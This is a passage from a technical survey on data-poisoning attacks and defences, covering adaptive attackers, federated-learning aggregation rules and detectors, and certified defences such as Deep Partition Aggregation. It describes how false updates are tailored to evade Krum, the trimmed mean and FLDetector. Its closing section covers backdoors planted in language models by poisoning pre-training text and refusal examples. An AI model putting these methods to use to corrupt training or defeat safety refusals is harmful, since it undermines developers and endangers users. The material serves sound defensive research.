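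The algorithm is contrived, and a better question is whether a modified algorithm could resist the stronger attacker. In 2022 Blanc and colleagues conjectured that such an algorithm always exists when the set of possible points is finite. They proved this for additive corruption, and showed that algorithms that use the sample only to estimate averages need no modification.

Blanc and Valiant later proved the general case. Take any algorithm that uses n points. The modified version asks for a larger sample of m points, lets the attacker corrupt it, picks n of the points at random and runs the original algorithm on those. The sample-adaptive attacker then has almost exactly the power over the modified algorithm that the sample-oblivious attacker has over the original, provided that

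m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

- **n** is the number of points the original algorithm uses.
- **m** is the number the modified algorithm must collect.
- **ε** is the permitted difference between the two situations. Take any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether a trained spam filter accepts a certain message. The highest probability of a yes that one attacker can bring about is within ε of the highest that the other can.
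- **d** is the largest number of values that a single point can take after corruption, counting its original value. It is 2 for deletions, because a point either stays or goes, and 2 for flipped labels when there are two classes. For nasty noise it is the number of all possible points.
- **O** means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Dominance lets a defender infer safety against a weak attacker from safety against a strong one. This theorem allows the reverse inference, but the defender needs more data. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) applies it to classifiers that add up weighted yes-or-no features. The paper proves its result for the oblivious attacker, whose corrupted points are independent of one another, then uses the theorem to extend the result to nasty noise.

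### Why a random subsample works

Blanc and Valiant show that a sample-adaptive attack, after subsampling, does not always look like an oblivious attack, which rules out the natural proof of the theorem. Suppose the points are fair coin flips and the attacker may change half of them. The attacker looks at the sample and makes it all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Two points drawn from the result always match, and each face is equally likely, a pattern that independent flips of a single coin cannot produce.

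A random choice between two oblivious attacks can produce the same result as the adaptive attack, if one replaces the fair coin with a coin that always lands heads and the other with a coin that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that a random mixture of oblivious attacks can always imitate the adaptive attack to within ε. The mixture's success is the average of its members' success, so at least one member does at least as well as the mixture. The adaptive attacker therefore has almost no advantage over the best oblivious attacker.

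The mixture has one component for each possible outcome of revealing k randomly chosen points of the corrupted sample. In the coin example, revealing one point is enough, because it determines all the others. In general, the pinning lemma guarantees that once enough points are revealed, small groups of the remaining points are nearly independent, as they would be under an oblivious attack.

The number k has to be large enough for near-independence, which requires k to be about n² ln d/ε². If k is too large, though, the attack is split into so many cases that some can exceed the limits on any oblivious attacker. Keeping the cases within those limits requires m to be about n² k ln d/ε². Substituting for k gives n⁴ (ln d)²/ε⁴, the bound in the theorem.

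### The price in data

For n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 480 billion points, ignoring the unstated constant. For nasty noise on CIFAR-10 images, ln d is about 17,000 instead of 0.69, which makes the bound about 600 million times larger. The theorem shows that the required data grows only polynomially, and nobody has shown that the fourth power is necessary.

However, some extra data is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of the numbers 1 to N from points drawn uniformly at random from it. Roughly √N points are enough against an oblivious attacker who deletes points, but roughly N are needed if the attacker sees the sample. For N = 1,000,000, that is about a thousand points versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The likely reason is that estimating a set's size from a small sample relies on repeated values,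 which an attacker who sees the sample can delete.

Canonne and co-workers had earlier found a similar separation for additive attacks when testing whether the mean of a bell-shaped distribution is zero. A task that takes n points against the oblivious attacker takes at least about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. Blanc and Valiant also prove that, for ordinary types of corruption, subsampling requires m to be at least about n ln d, so some dependence on d is unavoidable.

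If d is infinite, so is the bound, and the equivalence can fail completely. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved this in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, using a family of distributions over infinitely many possible points from earlier work by Ben-David and co-workers. An algorithm can learn to identify members of the family from a finite sample even if an oblivious attacker adds points. If the attacker sees the sample before adding points, no finite sample is enough to keep the error within a fixed multiple of the attacker's share. The attacker makes two distributions hard to tell apart by taking a sample from one and adding the points that a deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of the other.

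Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so d is finite in any real system, though it may be extremely large.

### What the theorem leaves out

The equivalence concerns only whether the attacker sees the sample. It does not make an attacker who can change only labels as strong as one who can replace whole examples, or an attacker with a small budget as strong as one with a large budget.

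It also assumes that the defender can collect more data. A company with a fixed set of a million examples would have to apply the formula in reverse. Even with ε and d set aside, the fourth root of a million is about 32, so the guarantee would cover only an algorithm that trains on about 32 examples.

The attacker in the theorem acts once, before the algorithm picks its subsample. An attacker who watches training may learn which examples the algorithm is using and choose the next poisoned ones accordingly, which removes the uncertainty that subsampling creates. The same problem arises in federated learning, where a server could treat one round's updates as a sample and the false ones as nasty noise, but the next round's updates depend on the model this round produces. An attacker who sees that model can respond to it, and the theorem doesn't cover this because it applies only to a single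 sample and a single run.

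## What goes wrong when defences are tested against different attackers?

Researchers often test a new defence under conditions they choose themselves, then compare the result with published figures for older defences. That comparison is fair only if the attackers had the same capabilities and the tests were otherwise alike, which is rare. Khan and colleagues recorded how the 50 papers in their survey tested defences for federated learning:

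| Choice made in the test | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| Identically distributed data (each client holds a random sample of the same pool) | about 50% |
| MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, as the only data | about 30% |
| Single gradients instead of the faster federated averaging | about 40% |
| Cross-device setting | 24% |
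| Results for individual clients | 4% |

The choice of attack and of a cross-device or cross-silo setting affects what kind of attacker the defence faces. The other choices, which concern the data, the training algorithm and the measure of success, can distort a ranking even when every defence faces the same attacker.

### Attacks designed for one rule

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all have proofs that seem to imply a minority of malicious workers can do little harm. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. A hundred workers trained a simple classifier on MNIST, all taking part in every round. The attacker controlled 20 workers and saw only their data. In each round, the attacker estimated which way every parameter was about to move and sent false updates to push it the other way.

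The malicious workers tailored their false updates to the aggregation rule. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, so they sent updates that were nearly identical to one another. When the server used the trimmed mean, they sent values that probably lay just beyond the honest ones at one end. The server discarded these, but it also discarded as many honest values at the other end, which skewed the average.

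The table shows the share of digits that the classifier got wrong.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Random noise | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Flipped labels | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| False updates designed for Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| False updates designed for the trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

Against random noise and flipped labels, the three rules look equally good. Against the attack designed for the trimmed mean, Krum is the best rule and the trimmed mean the worst. Against the attack designed for Krum, the order reverses. The attacker had the same access, budget and timing in both cases but expected a different rule. A researcher who tested all three rules with only the trimmed-mean attack would conclude that Krum is immune.

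The proofs are still correct. As Fang and colleagues point out, the bound on the trimmed mean's error ignores constant factors, so it treats errors of 1/√n and 100/√n as the same. The experiments also broke the bound's condition that all workers draw their data from the same source, because by default half the images of each digit went to one group of ten workers. The assumptions that failed were that attackers would not fit their updates to the rule and that an error of the right order would be small in practice.

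Fang and colleagues also compared false updates with poisoned data. They used ten days of computing time to produce 240 poisoned images, which raised a centrally trained classifier's error from 10% to 16%. When they spread the same images across 20 of 100 federated workers, error under the trimmed mean rose only from 12% to 13%. False updates from 20 workers raised it to 27%. A defence tested only against poisoned data may therefore do well because the attack was weaker.

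### A detector and the attack designed for it

The FLDetector paper had already tested its defence, which removes malicious clients during training, against the attack by Fang and colleagues. The defence did well, but the attack had been designed to defeat other defences.

In each round, FLDetector predicts every client's update by taking the client's previous update and correcting it for how much the shared model has changed since. Clients whose updates are far from the predictions over several rounds get a high suspicion score. If the scores fall into two groups, the server removes the clients in the higher-scoring group and restarts training.

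A malicious client can make the same prediction. In Khan and colleagues' attack, the client sends the predicted update plus a disturbance about as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual updates. They tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and with 5% to 20% of clients malicious. In 12 of the 24 combinations, FLDetector missed every malicious client. It caught all of them in only two, both on CIFAR-10, where it also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

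Such mistakes can leave the model worse off than if it had no detector. In one test on MNIST, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. FLDetector removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. This left 20 malicious clients among 64, raising their share from 20% to 31%.

FLDetector also missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, the handwriting data set. It had already missed them all when Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or labels instead of using the new attack, so that attack does not explain the result. They suggest that FEMNIST clients differ so much from one another that a false update doesn't stand out.

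Poor detection also harms FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack. The server stores every client's updates during training. After identifying the malicious clients, it repeats the training without them. It estimates most of the honest clients' updates from the stored ones, so those clients have less to compute. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and removed 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover raised accuracy only to 67%. Having clients compute real updates for longer at the start of the recovery raised accuracy to 70%.

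### Defences that need each client's history

FLDetector and FedRecover both rely on a client's earlier updates, which are available from ten hospitals that take part in every round but not from most phones.

Khan and colleagues ran one large cross-device test on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The server selected 50 of the 342,477 users in each of 1,500 rounds. With random selection, about 80% of users would never take part, 18% would take part once, and 2% more than once. FLDetector would have no previous update to predict a newcomer's behaviour from, and FedRecover would have almost no past updates to use. Khan and colleagues therefore consider both defences incompatible with this setting and did not test them there. FoolsGold also relies on users' past updates, so it has the same weakness.

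Khan and colleagues tested the plain mean against the attack by Fang and colleagues. The attack did serious harm when 20% of users were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were. Khan and colleagues conclude that the mean is robust when so few users are malicious.

The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The versions of the attack described for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median must keep false values moderate to get past the rule. An attacker who knew that the server used the plain mean could send far larger values. If 2% of clients were malicious, about 64% of rounds would include at least one of them. Even at the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, a malicious client would take part in seven or eight of the 1,500 rounds. The result may therefore come from testing a defence with an attack that was not designed for it, a mistake that Khan and colleagues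 warn against.

### Seventeen defences and fifteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues tried to make comparisons fairer by testing 17 defences against 15 attacks in a single framework. They ran each pairing on two data sets, with two training algorithms, and with data split both evenly and unevenly among clients, for 2,040 combinations in all. All clients took part in every round, so the attacker was always present.

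In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean data set and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the resulting update. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates that stand out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

The table shows averages over the training algorithms, the data splits and the attacks of each type. A good defence has high accuracy under update poisoning and a low success rate for data poisoning.

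| Defence | Accuracy under update poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under update poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of data poisoning, MNIST | Success of data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| Norm bounding | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
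| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |

On MNIST, Krum did worse than the plain mean against update poisoning but was among the best defences against data poisoning. Norm bounding, which Zhang and colleagues class as a defence against data poisoning, did well against update poisoning but made almost no difference to data poisoning. They conclude that some but not all defences designed for one type of attack also work against the other. They recommend Krum or Multi-Krum against data poisoning and FLAME against update poisoning.

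However, the table compares attackers' goals at least as much as their access. The update poisoners mostly tried to lower overall accuracy, while the data poisoners mostly tried to plant a backdoor. Five of the seven attacks listed as data poisoning also interfere with the client's training or its update, sometimes by enlarging the update. Enlarged updates are easy to spot, which may be one reason Krum did well.

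The attackers' knowledge also varied. A client can flip the signs of its own update without knowing anything about other clients, but several of the other attacks require the honest clients' updates. Zhang and colleagues describe the Krum version of the attack by Fang and colleagues. In the original tests, that version barely affected the trimmed mean. An average over all these attacks doesn't describe any one attacker. The defenders differ too, since FLTrust needs clean data that resembles the clients' own, and many servers have none.

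The number of attackers mattered more for some defences than for others. In a further test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy under update poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Krum's proof requires more than 50 clients when 24 are malicious, so the test with 24 attackers was just outside the proof's range.

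Random noise and sign flipping were among the most damaging update-poisoning attacks in the benchmark, which seems to contradict the warning about simple attacks. Part of the explanation is that "random noise" refers to two different attacks. Fang and colleagues drew their noise from the same range as the honest updates, so it did little harm. In the benchmark, the tester sets the size of the noise, and larger noise does more damage. Zhang and colleagues add that robust rules such as Krum and the median withstand crude attacks well. Several other defences do not, which lowers the average.

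### When the attacker stays the same

Some rankings change even when the attacker stays the same. In the benchmark, FLTrust was much better than DnC at stopping data poisoning on MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found similar problems in research on attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They repeated the original tests of four data-poisoning attacks on image classifiers and got success rates of 69% to 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time. Feature collision makes a poisoned picture resemble the target in the model's internal representation. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used data augmentation, the routine step of randomly flipping and cropping training images. The success rate of convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in the internal representation, fell from 88%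 to 19%.

Published success rates turned out to depend not only on the attack but also on the victim's network, the training method and the choice of pictures. Even the attacker's budget was hard to compare. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent pattern, and the feature collision and convex polytope attacks switched order.

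Other differences did concern the attacker. When convex polytope's designers compared it with feature collision, they limited how much their own attack could change each pixel but set no limit for feature collision. Feature collision's images were supposed to look natural, but one showed an unrecognisable cat.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with common rules, which makes it possible to tell the two sources of error apart:

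| Attack | CIFAR-10, victim's network known | CIFAR-10, network unknown | TinyImageNet, victim's network known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope does far better than the other attacks when the attacker knows the victim's network, but is indistinguishable from them when the attacker doesn't, so the change comes from the attacker's knowledge. Rankings can also change because of the data and the networks trained on them. Convex polytope beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, even though the attacker knows the network in both cases.

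Khan and colleagues found that the choice of dataset matters just as much for defences. When they tested the trimmed mean with federated averaging and 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by no more than about two points on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. FedRecover restored an attacked model to within a point of its original accuracy on MNIST, but left it 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10.

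How researchers divide the data among clients also affects the result. Two common methods for making clients' data uneven gave similar accuracy on Fashion-MNIST without an attack, 84% and 86% at the most uneven settings. Under attack, the trimmed mean reached 75% with one method and 59% with the other. The method that gave 75% creates groups of clients with similar data and gives all clients about the same amount. The other method varies both the amount and the mix from client to client, so honest updates differ more and false ones are easier to hide.

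A faster training algorithm can help one defence and hurt another. The original tests of FedRecover trained with single gradients for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used federated averaging and reached 98% in 50 rounds. The attack lowered this only to 96%, because the attacker had less time. But the same change weakened FLDetector. When 20% of clients were malicious in tests on Fashion-MNIST, the defence missed 30% of them with single gradients and all of them with federated averaging.

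Comparing a defence with a simple alternative also matters. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy. Restarting training with only the honest clients, and requesting as many new updates from them as FedRecover did, gave about 80% without stored history.

### Errors of measurement

Overall accuracy can make an attack seem less harmful than it is. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% when the classes were balanced. But the class left intact accounted for much of that 48%, and accuracy averaged over the ten classes was only 27%.

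An average over clients can mislead in the same way. In the FEMNIST test where an attack lowered overall accuracy to 66%, most clients had accuracy below that. A hospital deciding whether to join a federated system needs to know how well the model will work on its own patients.

The success of an attack on a single picture depends on which picture is chosen. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models on CIFAR-10 and scored each test picture by how often the models labelled it correctly during training. They then attacked the pictures with the highest and lowest scores. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the highest-scoring pictures and 94% of the time on the lowest-scoring ones. The attacker had the same knowledge and the same 1% budget in both cases. The score did not reliably predict success on TinyImageNet, perhaps because the models had too few images of each class to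 learn from.

### What a shared taxonomy can fix

If every paper stated a full attacker profile, readers could see that one defence was tested against an attacker controlling 20% of clients and another against one controlling 1%, or that only one of them was tested against a defence-aware attacker. They could also see that a defence that tracks clients over time is unsuitable where most clients appear only once. Two of the six pitfalls that Khan and colleagues list, naive attacks and limited settings, are largely problems that such profiles would reveal.

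The other four are easy data sets, evenly distributed data, slow training algorithms and unfair metrics, none of which an attacker profile covers. Two papers could describe the same attacker and still reach opposite conclusions because one used MNIST and the other CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore also need common data sets, training procedures and measures, and a fair comparison has to state what the defender has, such as FLTrust's clean data.

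A profile of the attacker also does not guarantee a strong test. A researcher can accurately state that the attacker may send any update from 20% of clients, but then test the defence only against harmless noise from those clients.

Another risk of a common benchmark is that designers may adjust their defences to stop the particular attacks in it. Krum would pass a benchmark that contained only the attack designed for the trimmed mean. The 15 attacks that Zhang and colleagues used are public, and a future defence could do well against all of them but fail against a small variation.

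The answer is to fix the attacker's capabilities and allow any attack within them. Knowledge of the defence is one of those capabilities, so if the attacker has it, each new defence needs a new attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues already compare attacks this way. In one of their tests, an attacker may alter 25 of 2,500 training images in any way that changes each pixel only slightly. A benchmark for defences could set similar limits and let anyone submit a better attack.

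This also makes comparisons harder, because the results then depend on how much skill and effort went into each attack. A defence may hold up only because nobody has found the right attack yet. Some comparisons are still possible. Fang and colleagues showed that, when the attacker sees every worker's update, their attack on the trimmed mean pushes the model as far the wrong way as possible in a single round. Their attack on Krum is only an approximation, yet it raised error to 80%, compared with 52% for the trimmed mean. A better attack on Krum would widen that gap, although an attack on the trimmed mean planned over many rounds might narrow it.

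## Can guarantees proved against different attackers be compared?

A certificate does not depend on how skilful the tester's attack was, but two certificates with the same numerical limit may cover very different attackers because their units can differ. One method may protect a prediction against 50 inserted examples, another against 50 flipped labels, and a third against small changes to the pixels of 50 images. Other limits are measured in compromised clients or, in Wang and Feizi's certificate, months of poisoning.

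Most certificates apply to one prediction at a time. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. It is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget against each input separately. If certified accuracy falls to 50% at ten insertions, a single set of ten insertions may still not be able to spoil half of the predictions at once.

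### Deep Partition Aggregation

The best-known certificate based on voting comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The method has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The defender trains one model on each partition. The same partition must always produce the same model, so the defender sorts the examples and fixes the random seed.
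3. Every model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting an example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. If the hash depended on the example's position in a list, one insertion could move all the later examples into different partitions and change every model.

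Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. The prediction then survives

ρ = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

insertions or deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. The formula divides by two because each changed vote can both leave the winner and go to the runner-up. With 250 partitions, 160 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and t = 0, the prediction survives 50 insertions or deletions. In the worst case, these leave the two labels tied at 110, and the original winner takes the tie.

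Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another, possibly in a different partition, so the same vote survives only 25 replacements. Under the theorem, a flipped label also counts as two changes. But if the hash uses only the pixels, a relabelled image stays in its partition, and the vote survives 50 flips.

Suppose one client contributes 600 of the examples. A hash that spreads them at random puts them in about 227 of the 250 partitions, so this client could overturn the vote alone. The defender can instead assign each client's data to a single partition. The vote then survives 50 compromised clients, however much data each one holds. This guarantee depends on reliable identities, because an attacker who can open 51 accounts exceeds the limit. The method also suits many phones better than a few hospitals, because ten hospitals fill at most ten partitions and each model would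 learn from only one hospital.

Levine and Feizi report these results, in which the last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%:

| Data set | What the attacker changes | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Inserts or deletes images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Inserts or deletes images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST | Flips labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
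| CIFAR-10 | Inserts or deletes images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inserts or deletes images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flips labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More models allow a wider voting margin, but each has less data to train on. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 pictures and is right only 35% of the time, so the larger ensemble tolerates fewer changes than the smaller one.

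The label-flip results come from a variant that assumes the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then use features learned from all 50,000 images and needs only the labels from its own partition, which explains the increase from 9 to 392. This variant sorts the images and assigns them to partitions in turn. Inserting one image would move every later image to the next partition, so the guarantee against 392 flips gives no protection against even one insertion.

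*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains stronger guarantees than Deep Partition Aggregation by using each example in several models. Further gains may be limited. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as any method could.

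Voting also helps against backdoors. For a picture with a trigger, the certificate shows that models trained without the poison would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, so *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. It requires randomised training. Call two data sets neighbours if they differ in one example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours A and B and any set of outcomes S,

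P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε limits how far one example can change the probability of any outcome, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. The same limit applies to an attacker who controls one example. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the defender caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum, which somewhat reduces the model's accuracy.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker changes more examples, because changing R examples multiplies ε by R. Suppose δ is 0, ε is 0.1, and a spam filter catches a certain message in 90% of training runs. If an attacker changes R examples, the chance of missing the message is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1R). This stays below a half up to R = 16, where it is 0.495. Training many filters and taking the majority answer therefore protects against 16 changes, though a single filter might still miss the message almost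 half the time. If ε is 1, the majority answer is safe against only one change.

The definition of neighbouring data sets determines whether a guarantee covers a single example or all of a client's data. For a client with 600 examples, an example-level ε of 0.1 becomes 60, which gives a bound of e^60, or more than 10²⁶, too large to guarantee anything. Client-level privacy treats two data sets as neighbours if they differ in all of one client's data. The server limits the length of each client's whole update and adds noise to the sum. The limit applies to whatever the client sends, so this guarantee covers false updates as well as false data. With ε at 0.1 per client, the spam filter's majority answer would stay the same even if 16 clients were compromised. With only ten hospitals, though, enough noise to hide one hospital's contribution would probably ruin the model.

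Multiplying ε by R is simple but gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) tracks the trade-off between ε and δ numerically throughout training. It also treats additions and removals separately. An attacker with 100 changes can divide them between adding and removing examples in 101 ways, and checking each one gives a stronger guarantee than using a single bound for all of them. The defender still has to train many models.

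Saxena and colleagues also found that a 2023 analysis by Liu and co-workers did not account for multiple poisoned examples landing in the same batch. R such examples can shift the sum of the gradients R times as far as one can, so the earlier certificates could overstate the protection.

Even two 2026 papers on the same method, Deep Partition Aggregation, count changes to the training data differently. Saxena and colleagues count a replacement as one change. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, point out that a replacement can affect two partitions if the hash depends on the example's content. For the vote of 160 to 60, the guarantee is 50 replacements under the first count and 25 under the second. The higher figure is correct only if the new example goes into the old one's partition, for instance because the defender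 assigns partitions by record number.

The guarantee from differential privacy also holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise, since an attacker who can predict it can choose poisoned examples to suit it. The Deep Partition Aggregation certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and every random seed.

### Following one model through training

Both approaches need many models. Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al., 2025) instead certifies a single model by keeping a range of possible values for each parameter.

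In the one-parameter model with ten clients, w starts at 0.5. If an attacker can flip the tenth client's label and the step size is 1, w ends the first step between 0.664 and 0.744. The calculation for the second step must allow for every value in that range and for further poisoning, so errors in the ranges build up. After training, a prediction is certified if every combination of parameters within the final ranges gives the same answer.

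The method covers both bounded changes and arbitrary replacements, and training with it typically takes less than twice as long. The calculation lets the attacker poison up to n examples in every batch. But the guarantee for the whole data set still covers at most n poisoned examples, because all of them might fall in one batch.

The ranges can be far too wide, because the calculation picks the n most damaging examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. The quick calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges whose widths added up to 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total of 15. A prediction without a certificate may therefore still be safe, and a gap between two defences' certified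 accuracy may be due more to the proofs than to the defences.

On MNIST with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every budget tested, but it used 3,000 models. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that training them would take about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their own method. Levine and Feizi's listed training times for their label-flip variant total only about eight hours on one graphics processor, not counting the shared features. The largest network in the 2025 experiments predicts steering angles for a self-driving car, and only its final layers were trained on data that might be poisoned.

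In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues built the exact calculation into their method, which solves the whole of training as one optimisation problem, a mixed-integer program. Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, and any bound it proves is a valid certificate. When an attack reaches the bound, the certificate is exact.

The linear models had 80 to 320 training examples, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. For a classifier with 100 examples, the solver proved which attack was worst only for up to five flipped labels. With more flips, its bound was still valid but not exact. It did better on a diabetes regression task, where it found the worst way to shift 50 of the 320 target values by up to 0.5 each. Earlier quick methods certified 0% accuracy on these small data sets, where each poisoned example has more influence.

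Faster computers alone are unlikely to make exact certificates practical for large networks. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that even for linear classifiers, computing exactly how much poisoning a prediction can withstand is NP-complete. Every known method for solving such problems exactly can take time that grows very rapidly with their size.

### Several limits at once

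Rose and Oprea describe an attacker by four numbers instead of one: how many training examples the attacker can corrupt, how much it can change each input, how much it can change each label, and how much it can change the input at test time. They certify a set of combinations of these numbers, because a defence that tolerates many small changes may tolerate only a few large ones.

The method trains each model on a random sample of the data, with noise added to the examples, and the models then vote on the prediction. Sampling leaves out most of the poisoned examples, and the noise obscures those that remain. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the resulting certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

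Several earlier certificates fit into this notation. A method by Rosenfeld and co-workers sets the limit on input movement to zero, so the attacker can only flip labels. Bagging, which uses random samples without noise, sets no limit on how far an input can move. RAB, a method by Weber and co-workers, fits less easily because it limits the total distance that all the training data moves. If an attacker moves m examples by up to ε each, the total distance is at most ε√m. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate that Weber and co-workers reported for telling 1s from 7s was a total distance of 2. If each image can move by 1, that covers four images out of 13,007.

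Rose and Oprea used the same limit of 1 per image and let the attacker also alter the test image by 1. Their certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the images (about 260) poisoned, while RAB's was already trivial beyond 0.5%.

Limiting the size of the changes helped only when the limit was tight. On the full MNIST set, the certificate was much stronger for changes of up to 1 than for unlimited changes, but with a limit of 2 the advantage almost disappeared. A defender who cannot rule out changes of size 2 might as well assume that the attacker can replace whole examples.

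### A procedure for comparing certificates

1. **State the full attacker profile for each certificate.** Include the conditions of the proof, such as clean images, unpredictable noise, a fixed order of examples or reliable client identities. State also whether the proof covers one prediction or the average error.
2. **Choose the attacker you expect and convert each certificate to that attacker's unit.** Turn percentages into counts first. A conversion is valid only if the certificate's attacker dominates the expected one, and many conversions work in one direction only.

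| The certificate covers | The expected attacker | Budget covered |
|---|---|---|
| ρ insertions or deletions | Replaces examples | ρ/2, rounded down |
| ρ insertions or deletions | Controls clients that each add up to c examples | ρ/c clients, rounded down |
| m replacements | Flips labels or alters inputs slightly | m examples |
| A total distance L across all the data | Moves each chosen example by up to ε | (L/ε)² examples, rounded down |
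| Flipped labels | Inserts or replaces examples | No valid conversion |
| A number of altered pixels per image | Alters every pixel slightly | No valid conversion |

3. **Plot certified accuracy against the converted budget, starting from zero.** On MNIST, the ensemble of 1,200 models is more accurate than the ensemble of 3,000 when nobody attacks. At 509 insertions, the larger ensemble still has a certified accuracy of 50% and the smaller one has less.
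4. **Mark the remaining pairs as not comparable.** For CIFAR-10, the certificates for 9 insertions or deletions and for 392 flipped labels can be compared if the attacker only flips labels. The first then covers at least four flips, and the second is far stronger. If the attacker replaces images, the first covers four replacements and the second covers none. A certificate for flipped labels and one for small changes to images cannot be compared at all, because neither covers anything that the other attacker can do.

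## Do these dimensions describe attacks on language models?

Most of the attackers described so far interfere with a single training run, but developers train a language model in several stages, each using different data from different people. The older dimensions can describe an attacker within any one stage, but they don't cover which stage the attacker reaches or how later stages affect the attack.

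### The stages and who can reach them

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page may get text into that collection. In the backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attacker could only add text this way, and knew nothing about the model's architecture, its later training or the format in which users' requests would reach it.

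In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which often come from crowd workers or open-source contributors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who replaces some of these pairs. The data set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) planted a backdoor that made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger.

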